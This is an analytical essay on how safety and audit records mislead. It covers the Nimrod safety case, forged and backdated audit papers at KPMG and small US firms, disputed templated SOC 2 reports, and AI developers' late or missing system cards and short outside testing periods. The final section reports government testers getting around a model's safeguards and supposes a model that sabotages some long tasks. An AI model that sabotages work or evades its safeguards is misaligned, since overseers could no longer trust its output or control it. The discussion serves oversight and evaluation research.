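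The paper by Hutchinson and colleagues on written safety documents helps explain why people come to trust them. Writing an assumption down makes it look more real. A plan can also satisfy the urge to solve a problem without anyone solving it, and in time staff may start managing the document instead of the danger. This closely fits the Nimrod case. Once the project team had entered "Tolerable" against H73, anyone who consulted the list would see a finished assessment, though nobody had properly studied the duct. But the paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens.

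Audits are supposed to catch such failures. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, examined 44 reports on major accidents. They collected the investigators' statements about what could have happened but did not, such as a claim that a better audit would have found a fault, and sorted them by content. This gave nine kinds of audit failure in four groups:

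- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was.
- They did not prompt timely action on known problems that were getting worse.
- People were confused about what the audit was for and what it covered.
- Auditors paid too little attention to critical hazards. Some concentrated on paperwork rather than operations, and some missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

The last of these is the most worrying for anyone who relies on audits, because praise gives managers a reason to stop looking. The results show what investigators think a good audit would have done in 44 organisations that later had a major accident. We can't use them to estimate how often audits fail, because the study did not include organisations where an audit found a hazard and no accident followed.

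### What an accident inquiry can prove

Every inquiry is written with hindsight, which affects some of its findings more than others. Haddon-Cave knew in 2009 that hazard H73 had killed 14 people. The officials who signed in 2004 did not know which hazard would prove fatal, and with 40% of the hazards still open, nothing about H73's status distinguished it from the others. Hindsight makes their failure to single it out look worse than it was. It doesn't affect the finding that they approved unfinished work, because anyone could have counted the open hazards at the time.

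It is less certain that a good safety case would have saved XV230. BAE Systems had already listed the fire hazard, so a careful team would probably have recognised how dangerous it was. The ministry would then have had to pay for a modification or restrict a fleet it badly needed. It might well have done so, but an inquiry cannot establish that.

There was also some dispute about the physical cause. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, so they worked from photographs and recovered recording equipment. BAE Systems responded to the report by saying that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and he rejected the coroner's view of its source. But he had no doubt that the hot duct ignited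 it. H73 was about the duct, so his criticism of the safety case stands whichever of them was right about the fuel.

It is harder to tell how much a bad document adds to the risk of an accident. Haddon-Cave described his twelve faults as general ones, so presumably other aircraft with poor safety cases went on flying without disaster. Three other oil companies mentioned walruses in their Gulf spill plans and had no blowout like BP's. If nearly everyone's documents are bad, finding a bad one after an accident does little to explain why that particular aircraft or well failed. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare good and bad documents across a whole industry, including companies that never had an accident.

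Readers of an inquiry report should also allow for how it is written. Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Accident Report Interpretation*, tested three versions of an accident report by asking readers how they would deal with the problems it described. The report's framing and style affected the remedies they proposed. A report that focuses on a neglected document may therefore lead readers to recommend better documents, when a different account of the same accident would have led them to recommend a new duct.

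Even so, inquiries are very good at showing how a false assurance comes about. Investigators can read the files and interview the people involved, so they may learn that an adviser never opened the reports, which no survey of finished safety cases would reveal.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the idea of a safety case is itself a problem, not only its careless use. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that confirmation bias leads engineers who have to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also complained that most of the literature on safety cases was opinion or advice on how to write one, with hardly any evidence that they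 worked.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of the psychological argument against them. Haddon-Cave called them "invaluable" when people use them properly, and wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", having the services or their regulator write them instead of industry, and giving front-line crews a major role. McDermid and Kelly wanted the writer to argue that "the risks are controlled", a more modest claim than that the system is safe, and to point out where more work was needed. Kelly added that someone with the right skills must challenge the argument, and that this person is too often missing.

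These are sensible reforms, but the Nimrod safety case already had an official critic in QinetiQ. A critic can correct for an author's bias only if the critic reads the document and the organisation is willing to delay the decision when the critic objects. Changing the title to "risk case" guarantees neither. Leveson's alternative has a similar weakness, because a team that believes its aircraft is "safe anyway" can be just as perfunctory in trying to show that it is unsafe.

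There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. The Health and Safety Executive's forecast of fewer deaths offshore relied on the operators' own risk estimates. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, makes the bolder claim that major accidents in the North Sea oil industry stopped recurring after safety cases were introduced. He argues, plausibly, that an operator who owns the safety case can fit the precautions to the installation, while a uniform rule may do harm. As an example, he describes an apparently sensible regulation that stopped operators from concentrating the available water where it would have done the most good.

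His comparison can't settle whether safety cases prevent major accidents, because such accidents are rare. If safety cases had no effect and major accidents happened once every 15 years on average, the chance of none in the 25 years after 1995 would still be about 19%. He also can't separate the effect of safety cases from that of the industry's other safety spending after Piper Alpha.

Leveson's preferred example, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, has better numbers. The navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the last of these, the *Thresher*, it set up SUBSAFE, which requires documentary proof of the materials and workmanship in every part that keeps water out. It has since lost one submarine, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which it had not certified under the programme. A change that large is unlikely to be luck. But submarines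 also improved in other ways after 1963, and SUBSAFE combines strict records with design rules, training and frequent audits, so nobody can say how much the records contributed.

People who work on safety cases know that they lack this evidence. In *Safety Cases*, Ibrahim Habli and his co-authors ask what needs safety cases are supposed to meet, how they meet them, and which research methods could show whether they do. Crashes and explosions are too rare to show within a reasonable time whether safety cases work. Researchers could instead count smaller failures, such as fuel leaks, on installations that adopt safety cases at different times. They could also plant known faults in a design and see whether the people writing its safety case find them.

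## Audit evidence created for the inspector

In 2017 inspectors from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, reviewed KPMG's audit of the construction and services company Carillion. Members of the audit team gave them meeting minutes and a spreadsheet that the team had made during the inspection, and said that both came from the audit, which had ended months earlier. The false date was the main deception at KPMG, whereas the inquiry into the Nimrod safety case accused nobody of backdating.

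An audit team that expects an inspection has a strong motive to fill gaps in its file, because a gap suggests that the team skipped something.

### The KPMG papers

An independent tribunal heard the case over five weeks in early 2022. According to the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022), it found that KPMG staff had misled inspectors in two reviews. In the review of the 2014 audit of Regenersis, they produced a working paper on goodwill, the part of an acquired business's price that its separate assets do not account for. The working paper described audit work the team had not done.

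The Carillion minutes recorded meetings between KPMG's main audit team and the auditors of Carillion's overseas businesses. The spreadsheet set out how the team had chosen which construction contracts to test. Those involved ranged from a partner to an assistant manager, according to *The Executive Counsel to the FRC v KPMG*, a case summary by QEB Hollis Whiteman, the barristers' chambers that represented the regulator. The team passed the papers off as audit documents that someone had forgotten to file, according to Highley, Bubb Humfryes and Grantham's *The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal's Decision in KPMG* (2023).

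The assistant manager, Pratik Paw, was 25 and had not yet qualified as an accountant. His manager told him to copy the minutes into an old document. He said he had followed the instruction without thinking, but the tribunal could see no reason for it except to pass the minutes off as written at the time, according to City A.M.'s *Junior KPMG auditor 'should have questioned' manager's instructions, tribunal says*. The tribunal found that he had acted without integrity, though not dishonestly.

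| Person and rank | Papers | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Meehan, partner | Carillion minutes and spreadsheet | £250,000 fine, excluded for 10 years |
| Alistair Wright, senior manager | Regenersis paper, Carillion minutes | £45,000 fine, excluded for 8 years |
| Adam Bennett, manager, later senior manager | All three | £40,000 fine, excluded for 8 years |
| Richard Kitchen, senior manager | Carillion minutes and spreadsheet | £30,000 fine, excluded for 7 years |
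| Pratik Paw, assistant manager | Carillion minutes | Severe reprimand |

The exclusions were from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. A sixth auditor, the director Stuart Smith, settled before the hearing and accepted that he had recklessly misled the Regenersis inspectors. He paid £150,000 and left the institute for three years. The tribunal reduced KPMG's fine from £20 million to £14.4 million because the firm had reported the matter, cooperated and admitted liability.

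The misconduct was passing the minutes off as ones written during the audit. The tribunal did not find that they gave a false account of the meetings. The regulator's lawyers had brought a separate charge about their content against Meehan, Wright and Kitchen, but failed to prove it.

### What was wrong with the Carillion audit itself

The 2022 case was only about the inspections. The complaint did not allege that KPMG had done either audit badly, and forged minutes alone can't prove that it had, because a team might hold a good meeting and forget to take minutes.

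The regulator examined the Carillion audits in separate investigations. KPMG signed a clean opinion on Carillion's 2016 accounts on 1 March 2017. In July and September that year Carillion announced expected losses of just over £1 billion, mainly on its contracts, and in January 2018 it went into liquidation. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023) lists the penalties. The FRC fined KPMG £26.5 million, reduced to £18.55 million, for the audits of 2014 to 2016. A related KPMG company paid a further £2.45 million over the 2013 audit. Meehan received another fine and another ten-year exclusion, to run alongside the first.

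Most of the findings concern poor auditing, such as accepting management's optimistic forecasts without challenge, but some concern how the team kept the audit file. The FRC's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1* explains that in several areas the team finished its audit work more than six weeks after signing the opinion, then recorded the work as if it had been done before the signing. Meehan also sometimes told his staff to record that he had reviewed a paper without making sure that he had. The file therefore already contained misleading dates before anybody prepared for the inspection.

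In its 2023 decisions, the regulator found that Meehan had lacked integrity in recording his reviews, but it did not find dishonesty and thought most of the breaches were unintentional. This makes the case more useful as a guide to ordinary practice. A busy team can let its records fall six weeks behind without intending to deceive anyone, and by the time of an inspection it may no longer be able to say truthfully which work came before the audit opinion.

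### From the notice to the handover

The best step-by-step account of this kind of forgery is the US PCAOB's *Order Instituting Disciplinary Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing Sanctions* (2025). It concerns Heber Maughan, a partner at the firm MaughanSullivan, who settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In December 2019 the PCAOB told Maughan that it would inspect his firm. He could guess which audit the inspectors would read, because the firm had issued only one opinion on a listed company in the period under review. Auditors often get such notice, and some use it legitimately to find old papers and make sure the right people are available. Others use it to improve the file. After Henry Mendoza, the managing partner of a Californian firm, received a notice, he called a firm-wide meeting and said the papers needed to be "cleaned up", according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB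 Settles Charges with Audit Firms and Auditors*. He had staff fill in checklists that they had left incomplete during the audit.

At the accounting firm McGladrey, staff preparing for an inspection found on 3 December 2010 that they had no signed engagement letter and no cash-flow worksheet for a 2009 audit. According to The Progressive Accountant's *PCAOB Bars McGladrey Partner*, they asked the client for a letter, which arrived a week later, and one of them made a new worksheet and backdated it to 6 March 2010. They had done nothing wrong until then, and could have added both documents openly, with a note saying when they were added, who prepared them and why, as the audit standard requires.

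Maughan made three papers in late January 2020, more than eight months after he should have closed the file. Two were standard checklists that he had bought from a publisher. They already listed the steps, so he mostly had to enter initials and dates beside each one and, for some, a short description of the work. Forging such a checklist takes very little effort, much less than the audit work it describes. It also looks exactly like an honest one, because auditors all over the country fill in the same form.

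He dated one checklist's conclusion 2 February 2019 and the other's 8 March 2019. Each conclusion stated that the work and evidence in that area "are adequately documented". He had therefore vouched for the documents as of dates when the checklists themselves, among the most important of those documents, did not yet exist.

A computer dates a new file by its own clock, whatever date is written on the page. Staff at Raines & Fischer, a New York audit firm, changed their computers' clocks before they created the papers, King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Firm and Three Partners for Attempting to Deceive Inspection Staff* (2024) reports. They also printed documents to PDF, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Punishes New York Audit Firm, Three Partners for Deceiving Inspection Staff* (2024). A spreadsheet in its original format may show who created it and when, and contains the formulas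 behind each figure, while a PDF of it usually shows only the figures and when the PDF was made. Many firms send PDFs for innocent reasons, so an inspector can't treat one as proof of wrongdoing, but can ask for the original.

In early February 2020 Maughan gave the inspectors the file. He spoke and wrote to them several times during the inspection, sometimes about the documents, but never mentioned that three of them were only a few weeks old. Auditors can break the rules at this stage without telling an outright lie. The Securities and Exchange Commission upheld sanctions against a firm and three people for altering files and handing them over without disclosing the changes (*In the Matter of the Application of Kabani & Company, Inc*, 2017).

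Maughan did it again at the next inspection, on a larger scale. He began creating and changing papers in December 2022, on the day he heard about the inspection. The following March, when he learned which four audits the inspectors had chosen, he added ticks and comments to schedules supplied by clients to record checks that his firm had supposedly made. For three of the audits, he drew up a list giving dates in March, April and August 2022 for a second accountant's review of each paper, but several of those papers did not exist until December or later. He also converted everything to PDF.

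By then the PCAOB's enforcement staff were also looking into the firm. In 2022 they had asked for the final files of three audits. Maughan rewrote most of one file before sending it, more than two years after the file should have been closed. When the staff sent a formal demand in July 2023 for the files of twelve audits, he created new papers for two of them. In total he altered the files of eight audits.

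The PCAOB barred him from auditing listed companies and fined him $10,000. It would have fined him $75,000 if he could have afforded it. A regulator can't deter a small firm with a fine the firm can't pay, so in such cases the ban has to provide most of the deterrence. Raines & Fischer and three of its partners paid $465,000 between them, and the firm permanently lost its registration. One of the three, the managing partner, had not altered the papers himself, but he knew about the alterations before both inspections and let the files go out. All four settled without admitting or denying the findings.

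### How forgeries come to light

The FRC's inspectors questioned the Carillion team and had the false papers, but it was KPMG that exposed the forgery. The tribunal wrote that "it is only because KPMG self-reported the underlying facts" that anyone learned of the misconduct. According to the FRC's *Disciplinary Tribunal Report following sanctions against KPMG LLP and others* (2022), the firm then carried out three reviews after consulting the regulator. It also handed over the emails from the time, which the tribunal called, along with other documents, fundamental to its decisions.

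Emails make good evidence because people send them to get something done that day, and because copies end up on several computers. Someone can forge a set of minutes in an afternoon, but can't easily delete every copy of the email asking a colleague to help.

KPMG's fine fell by 28%, and Highley and colleagues, who advise accountants on such cases, concluded that firms have a strong incentive to report themselves. The incentive is much weaker for the person who created the evidence. The firm kept its licence and much of the tribunal's goodwill, while four of its former staff were barred from their professional body for between seven and ten years. A regulator that relies on self-reporting therefore depends on someone else in the firm finding out and being willing to report it.

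Inspectors can detect other forgeries from evidence in the records themselves, if they can get access to it. In Maughan's lists of review dates, for example, the PDF shows an accountant's approval in April 2022. That looks normal, but the original file was not created until December, so the accountant could not have approved it in April. Each new paper also refers to others, and its dates have to be consistent with theirs, so a more thorough forgery has more dates that the forger can get wrong.

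Copies held by outsiders are even better evidence. At McGladrey the missing engagement letter had to come from the client, who would have had a record of sending it in December. An auditor can change a clock in its own office, but not those at the client's office or the bank. Inspectors could more often ask the client for its copy of a document instead of asking the auditor.

Shorter deadlines for closing audit files also help. The PCAOB shortened its deadline partly to reduce the "window of opportunity for improper alteration", according to the Federal Register. But Maughan began altering files many months after his deadlines had passed. A deadline works only if later access to the file is blocked or recorded.

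### Firms that admit the papers are late

A firm with a gap in its file can admit it. Such cases are seldom memorable, but they do occur, and the regulator still punishes the firm for the gap.

Goldman & Co., a small American firm, signed an audit report on 30 March 2023 and had until 14 May to complete the file. The file was 17 days overdue on 31 May, when the PCAOB told the firm that it had selected the audit for inspection. The PCAOB disciplined the firm for missing the deadline, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Three Accounting Firms Got in Trouble for Breaking PCAOB Rules*.

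Heaton & Co. had much bigger gaps. For one audit, the firm wrote more than 90% of the papers almost two years late, after investigators asked for them. For two others, it made large additions just before an inspection, although it generally told the inspectors about them. The PCAOB (2025) fined the firm $35,000 and a partner $25,000, and withdrew the firm's registration, allowing it to reapply after two years.

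Natalie Murphy, another partner at the same firm, told the inspectors that the papers for two of the audits they had asked for were complete and only needed compiling, but a substantial part was unfinished. Days before she handed over one file, she gathered new evidence and carried out new audit checks. She then told the inspectors that the firm had finished all its checks before signing the audit report. The PCAOB (2025) fined her $50,000 and barred her for at least five years.

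A firm can correctly date a record, label it as written late, and still mislead the reader about when it did the work. If an engineer writes up tests in May and labels the record "written up late", a reader would assume she ran them earlier, perhaps in March. If she ran them in May, after the model had gone on sale, the label is true but deeply misleading. A late record therefore needs two dates, one for the writing and one for the work.

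The penalties suggest that lying is punished more heavily than being late, but they are a poor measure of how much more. Murphy led the audits, while the Heaton partner only reviewed them, so she would probably have received the heavier penalty anyway. Firm size also matters. In July 2026 the PCAOB fined BDO's Brazilian firm $300,000, far more than it fined Raines & Fischer for forgery, although King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Brazilian Audit Firm for Audit Failures and Quality Control Violations* (2026) mentions no altered work papers. The Brazilian firm had failed to archive more than 40 work papers from its technology specialists and skipped planned tests on accounting entries with a high risk of fraud, and its internal inspections had missed these problems.

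### Conclusions written before the evidence

Auditors who forge a missing document usually already know the result of the audit. But a favourable conclusion can also be written first, with the evidence collected later or never. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of doing this for hundreds of companies. Delve's chief executive has denied it.

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security certificates. The most common one in the United States is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. The company describes its own security measures, and the accountant is supposed to decide how to test them, run the tests and write the conclusions. A Type II report covers how the measures worked over a period, three months in this case. Large customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before buying software.

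The accuser, deepdelver (2026), claims in *Delve* to work for one of the company's clients and to have compared notes with staff at others. In late December 2025, hundreds of clients received an email saying that Delve had publicly exposed a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports. deepdelver analysed 494 of the SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492.

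The shared sentences show that the reports came from one template, but not whether an accountant tested anything. Companies that buy the same software and adopt the same standard policies will describe themselves in the same words, and lawyers reuse contract clauses without anyone calling it fraud.

A more serious allegation is that conclusions were written before clients had supplied basic information. According to deepdelver, some of the drafts already contained the accountant's tests, the results and the favourable opinion, although the clients had not yet provided a description of their company, a network diagram or a signature.

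All 259 Type II reports stated that the accountant could not test how the company handled security incidents because the company had not had any, and all of them left the same word out of that sentence. deepdelver accepts that 259 companies might have had no incidents, and the arithmetic supports that caution. If each company independently had a 1% chance of a reportable incident in three months, the chance that none of them had one would be about 7% (0.99^259). If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 77%.

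All 259 reports also stated that no customer had left during the period and that people's roles had not changed significantly. This is harder to explain, because customers often leave and roles often change, especially at start-ups. If each company had only a 5% chance of losing a customer in three months, the chance that none of them did would be less than one in 500,000. At least some of the reports are therefore probably wrong, however good the companies' security was.

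deepdelver also describes the process from a client's side. Delve's website offered the company a public page listing its security measures before it had done any work, and the software supplied minutes of board meetings that had never happened, ready to accept. For some existing employees who had not completed their training or background checks, Delve allegedly marked the checks as passed. Some customers accepted the finished report without apparently reading it. Others asked for the report of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The company had never had one, and it lost several deals. These customers did what an inspector can do with any summary, which is to ask for the document underneath.

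Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the claims were false and that their reports were still valid. He said the exposed document was for internal use and linked to drafts. Delve also published an article stating that "no two audit reports are the same". That could be literally true even if, as deepdelver says, the reports differ only in the client's name, description, diagrams and signature.

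The dispute is about what happened to the drafts. If accountants later ran their own tests and changed the results where necessary, Delve had drafted too much in advance, but the final reports could still be sound. deepdelver claims that the accounting firms signed the template unchanged. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports would help to settle this, and so would the accountants' own notes of their tests, if they have any. The files can be checked without trusting the person who leaked them. This matters because the leaker is anonymous, and so hard to assess, and admits that his or her own company gave a customer false answers and kept quiet about it.

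### How common is it?

The PCAOB's *Enforcement Spotlight*, whose most recent case is from February 2017, lists 33 orders for failing to cooperate with inspections and 28 for obstructing investigations or helping a firm to do so. Most of these orders involved altered documents. By then the board had withdrawn the registration of 18 firms and barred 45 people. The list includes Deloitte's Brazilian firm, so the problem is not limited to small practices that can't afford enough staff.

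We can't work out from these figures what share of audit files contain forged papers. We would need to know how many files the inspectors examined, how closely, and how many forgeries they missed, as they did the KPMG papers. The PCAOB has to keep its proceedings confidential until they are over, as Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* notes, so any count leaves out the cases still in progress. A rise in the number of orders might mean more forgery or better inspectors.

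A better method is to watch a sample of the work and compare it with the records. Researchers have done this in operating theatres. Many hospitals use a safety checklist based on one that the World Health Organization published in 2008. Before the first incision, the team is supposed to stop and confirm details aloud, such as the patient's name and the operation. The hospital then records whether the team used the checklist.

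For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations on children at an American hospital. The hospital's records showed that staff had completed the checks before incision in all of them. The observers saw no team complete the whole list. On average, teams carried out 4 of the 13 checks.

No team completed the checklist in the 142 operations observed, so the true completion rate at that hospital was probably below about 2%, assuming those operations were typical. A record of a completed checklist there therefore gave almost no information about whether the team had completed it. Nobody had to forge the records afterwards. Staff presumably ticked the box at about the right time on the day, so a check on the date would have found nothing wrong. Some may have taken the tick to mean that they had paused and confirmed the main points, rather than covered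 all 13.

A larger British study, *Compliance and Use of the World Health Organization Checklist in UK Operating Theatres* (Pickering and colleagues, 2013), covered 294 operations in five hospitals. Researchers watched what teams did but did not compare it with the hospital records. Teams attempted the checks before incision in 87% of operations, but the checks at the end in only 9%. Only 55% of the attempts before incision covered all the information. The American hospital's result may therefore be extreme, but in Britain too, many checks could have been skipped or left incomplete in operations recorded only as "checklist done".

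Observers can also misjudge the gap between the record and the work. They may miss a check that two people make quietly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. People also tend to take more care when they know someone is watching, which would make the gap look smaller. Researchers can avoid this second problem by repeating a measurement without warning, as economists did with factory pollution readings in Gujarat, India.

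The surgical figures can't be applied to audit files, because far more people would presumably tick a box too readily than change the clock on a computer. But the figures do suggest that counting forgeries misses most false records, since many are written on time by people who wouldn't consider them false.

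## AI labs' safety reports that came late or not at all

Anyone can check whether an AI developer's safety report came out on time by comparing the date of the model's public announcement with the date on its system card. The comparison doesn't show when the developer ran its tests, but it can cover punctual developers as well as careless ones, which accident inquiries and enforcement cases rarely do.

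Critics complain that the developers in this section published safety reports late or not at all, left one version of a product out of a report, or reinterpreted the rule they were supposed to follow. Nobody has shown that any of these developers forged or backdated a safety record.

### Release dates and report dates

Six of the releases below drew complaints about missing or late reports: deep research (an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long answers), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 4, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. The other releases are included for comparison.

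| Model | Released | Safety report | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | Early 2025 | Weeks later | 14 or more |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 21 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | No report |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 17 July 2025 | No report by then |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
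| GPT-5 update on users in distress | 3 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | No report |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | No report |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
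| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October update | Unconfirmed | 7 October 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Unconfirmed | 26 October 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By 13 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By 13 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The time between the model's release and the report's is known for ten of these reports, and seven of the ten came out within about a day of the model. All seven are OpenAI's, and the table includes only a selection of launches, so the proportion is not an estimate for the industry.

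OpenAI published safety reports on time for its two largest launches of autumn 2026. It announced GPT-6 Astra in its *Safety overview* (2026) on the date printed on its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day GPT-6.2 launched according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). For four other autumn releases, only the launch date or the report date is firm, not both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is dated 7 October, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, is dated 26 October. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) shows that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon were both out by 13 November.

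In October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives both dates, reported the change 24 days later. A late report on a safety improvement is less worrying than a late report on a more capable model, although a change meant to help distressed users could still make the model worse at something else.

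### The developers' answers

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still had not published it a week later.

In July 2023, Google promised at the White House to publish reports, including tests for dangerous capabilities, on all its major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. None of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote sets a deadline, whereas an American auditor has 14 days to close a file. Google could therefore argue that it had not broken its promises, and a spokesperson called any suggestion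 otherwise "inaccurate".

The report Google published in mid-April was six pages long. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), the company called the model a "preview" and said a fuller technical report would follow when it released the final version to everyone. But it had also said it was making the preview widely available to American college students. If a developer can choose which version counts as the release, it can also choose when its report is due. OpenAI also released Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*), but it published the report on the first day, so most customers could read it before they could use the model.

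OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks. This reason fits the White House promise, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's threshold for withholding it. Outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold, and the fact that OpenAI had better models did not make this one any safer.

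Elon Musk's company xAI did not answer questions about a safety report on Grok 4. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes the only defence offered, which came from Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who advises xAI. He wrote that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks works for a competitor, but a report would have answered his questions.

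When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3, because both used the same underlying model. It described the Pro version of GPT-5 as the ordinary model with a setting that does more computing in parallel for each answer. The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, stay the same. The argument is that a developer that has tested the ordinary model thoroughly has also tested Pro, since a determined user could ask the ordinary model the same question many times and pick the best answer.

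Tests of the ordinary model can stand in for tests of the Pro version only if they allowed for many attempts. Suppose a model solves a dangerous problem one time in five. A system that makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a right answer will succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). OpenAI has partly accepted this point. It ran separate biological tests on GPT-5 Pro because the ordinary model was already close to a risk threshold and Pro's extra computing could improve the results. For GPT-5.5, it said it would test Pro separately in some cases where the setting could materially change the risk.

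OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.4 included the Pro version's scores on some capability benchmarks, but the system card covered only the Thinking version. OpenAI may have had good reason to think that Pro did not need separate safety tests, but the card did not give that reason, which would have taken one sentence and a few minutes to write.

### Late reports and late tests

Suppose a developer releases a model on 10 April and publishes the system card on 1 May. Those dates don't show when the developer tested the model. If it tested in March, the public waited until three weeks after the release for the results, but the developer could have acted on a bad result before the release. If it tested in late April, customers were using the model before anyone had checked what it could do.

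Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, considered two explanations. The missing results suggested to him that Google had not finished its safety tests before release and still hadn't finished them. He also thought Google might have completed the tests and adopted a policy of withholding results until the model was available to all its users. Google's own statement supports the second explanation, but Google is an interested party, and the missing results are only weak evidence for the first.

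Outside testers can help to settle such questions because they keep their own records. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from public documents, reports that METR, a research group that tests how well AI models work on their own, received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. OpenAI could not have changed those dates without METR's help. Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government testers had seen Gemini 2.5 Pro.

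Some testing continues after a release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and says outside experts kept testing versions of the model until late June. Developers should keep testing models that people are using, but they shouldn't present the later results as part of the case for releasing the model.

### How long outside testers had

miclchen gathered the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed, using Claude Opus 4.6 to do the research and then spot-checking the results. The testers include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which are government bodies, and two private organisations, Apollo Research and SecureBio.

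| Model | Released | Tester and time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Invited experts, about 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR, 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR, 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR, about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR, 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR, three weeks |
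| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo, less than a week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR, two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI, 8 days; CAISI, a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI, 3 working days; CAISI, a week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 working days for evaluation as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. None of the later models in the table clearly meets that standard. GPT-5 comes closest, because METR received a first version of the model 20 working days before the release, although METR's evaluation took only three weeks.

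The figures cover only cases where a developer or tester disclosed how long testers had access, and many have not. Developers that disclose short periods therefore look worse than developers that disclose nothing. Testers also may not have been able to start work on the day they received access. They sometimes tested a slightly different version of the model from the one released, as when METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5.

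Testers can find a serious weakness in a few days. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that British government testers found a way around the model's safeguards in about 10 hours. The method worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests when the testers allowed up to 200 tries at each.

It is much harder to show in a few days that a weakness does not exist. Suppose a model sabotages one long task in 200, and the testers can read the records of 20 such tasks a day. In three days they would read 60 records and have about a 26% chance of seeing any sabotage. In 20 days they would read 400 and have about an 87% chance. More computers would let them run more tasks, but a person, or another AI system the testers trust, would still have to read the results.

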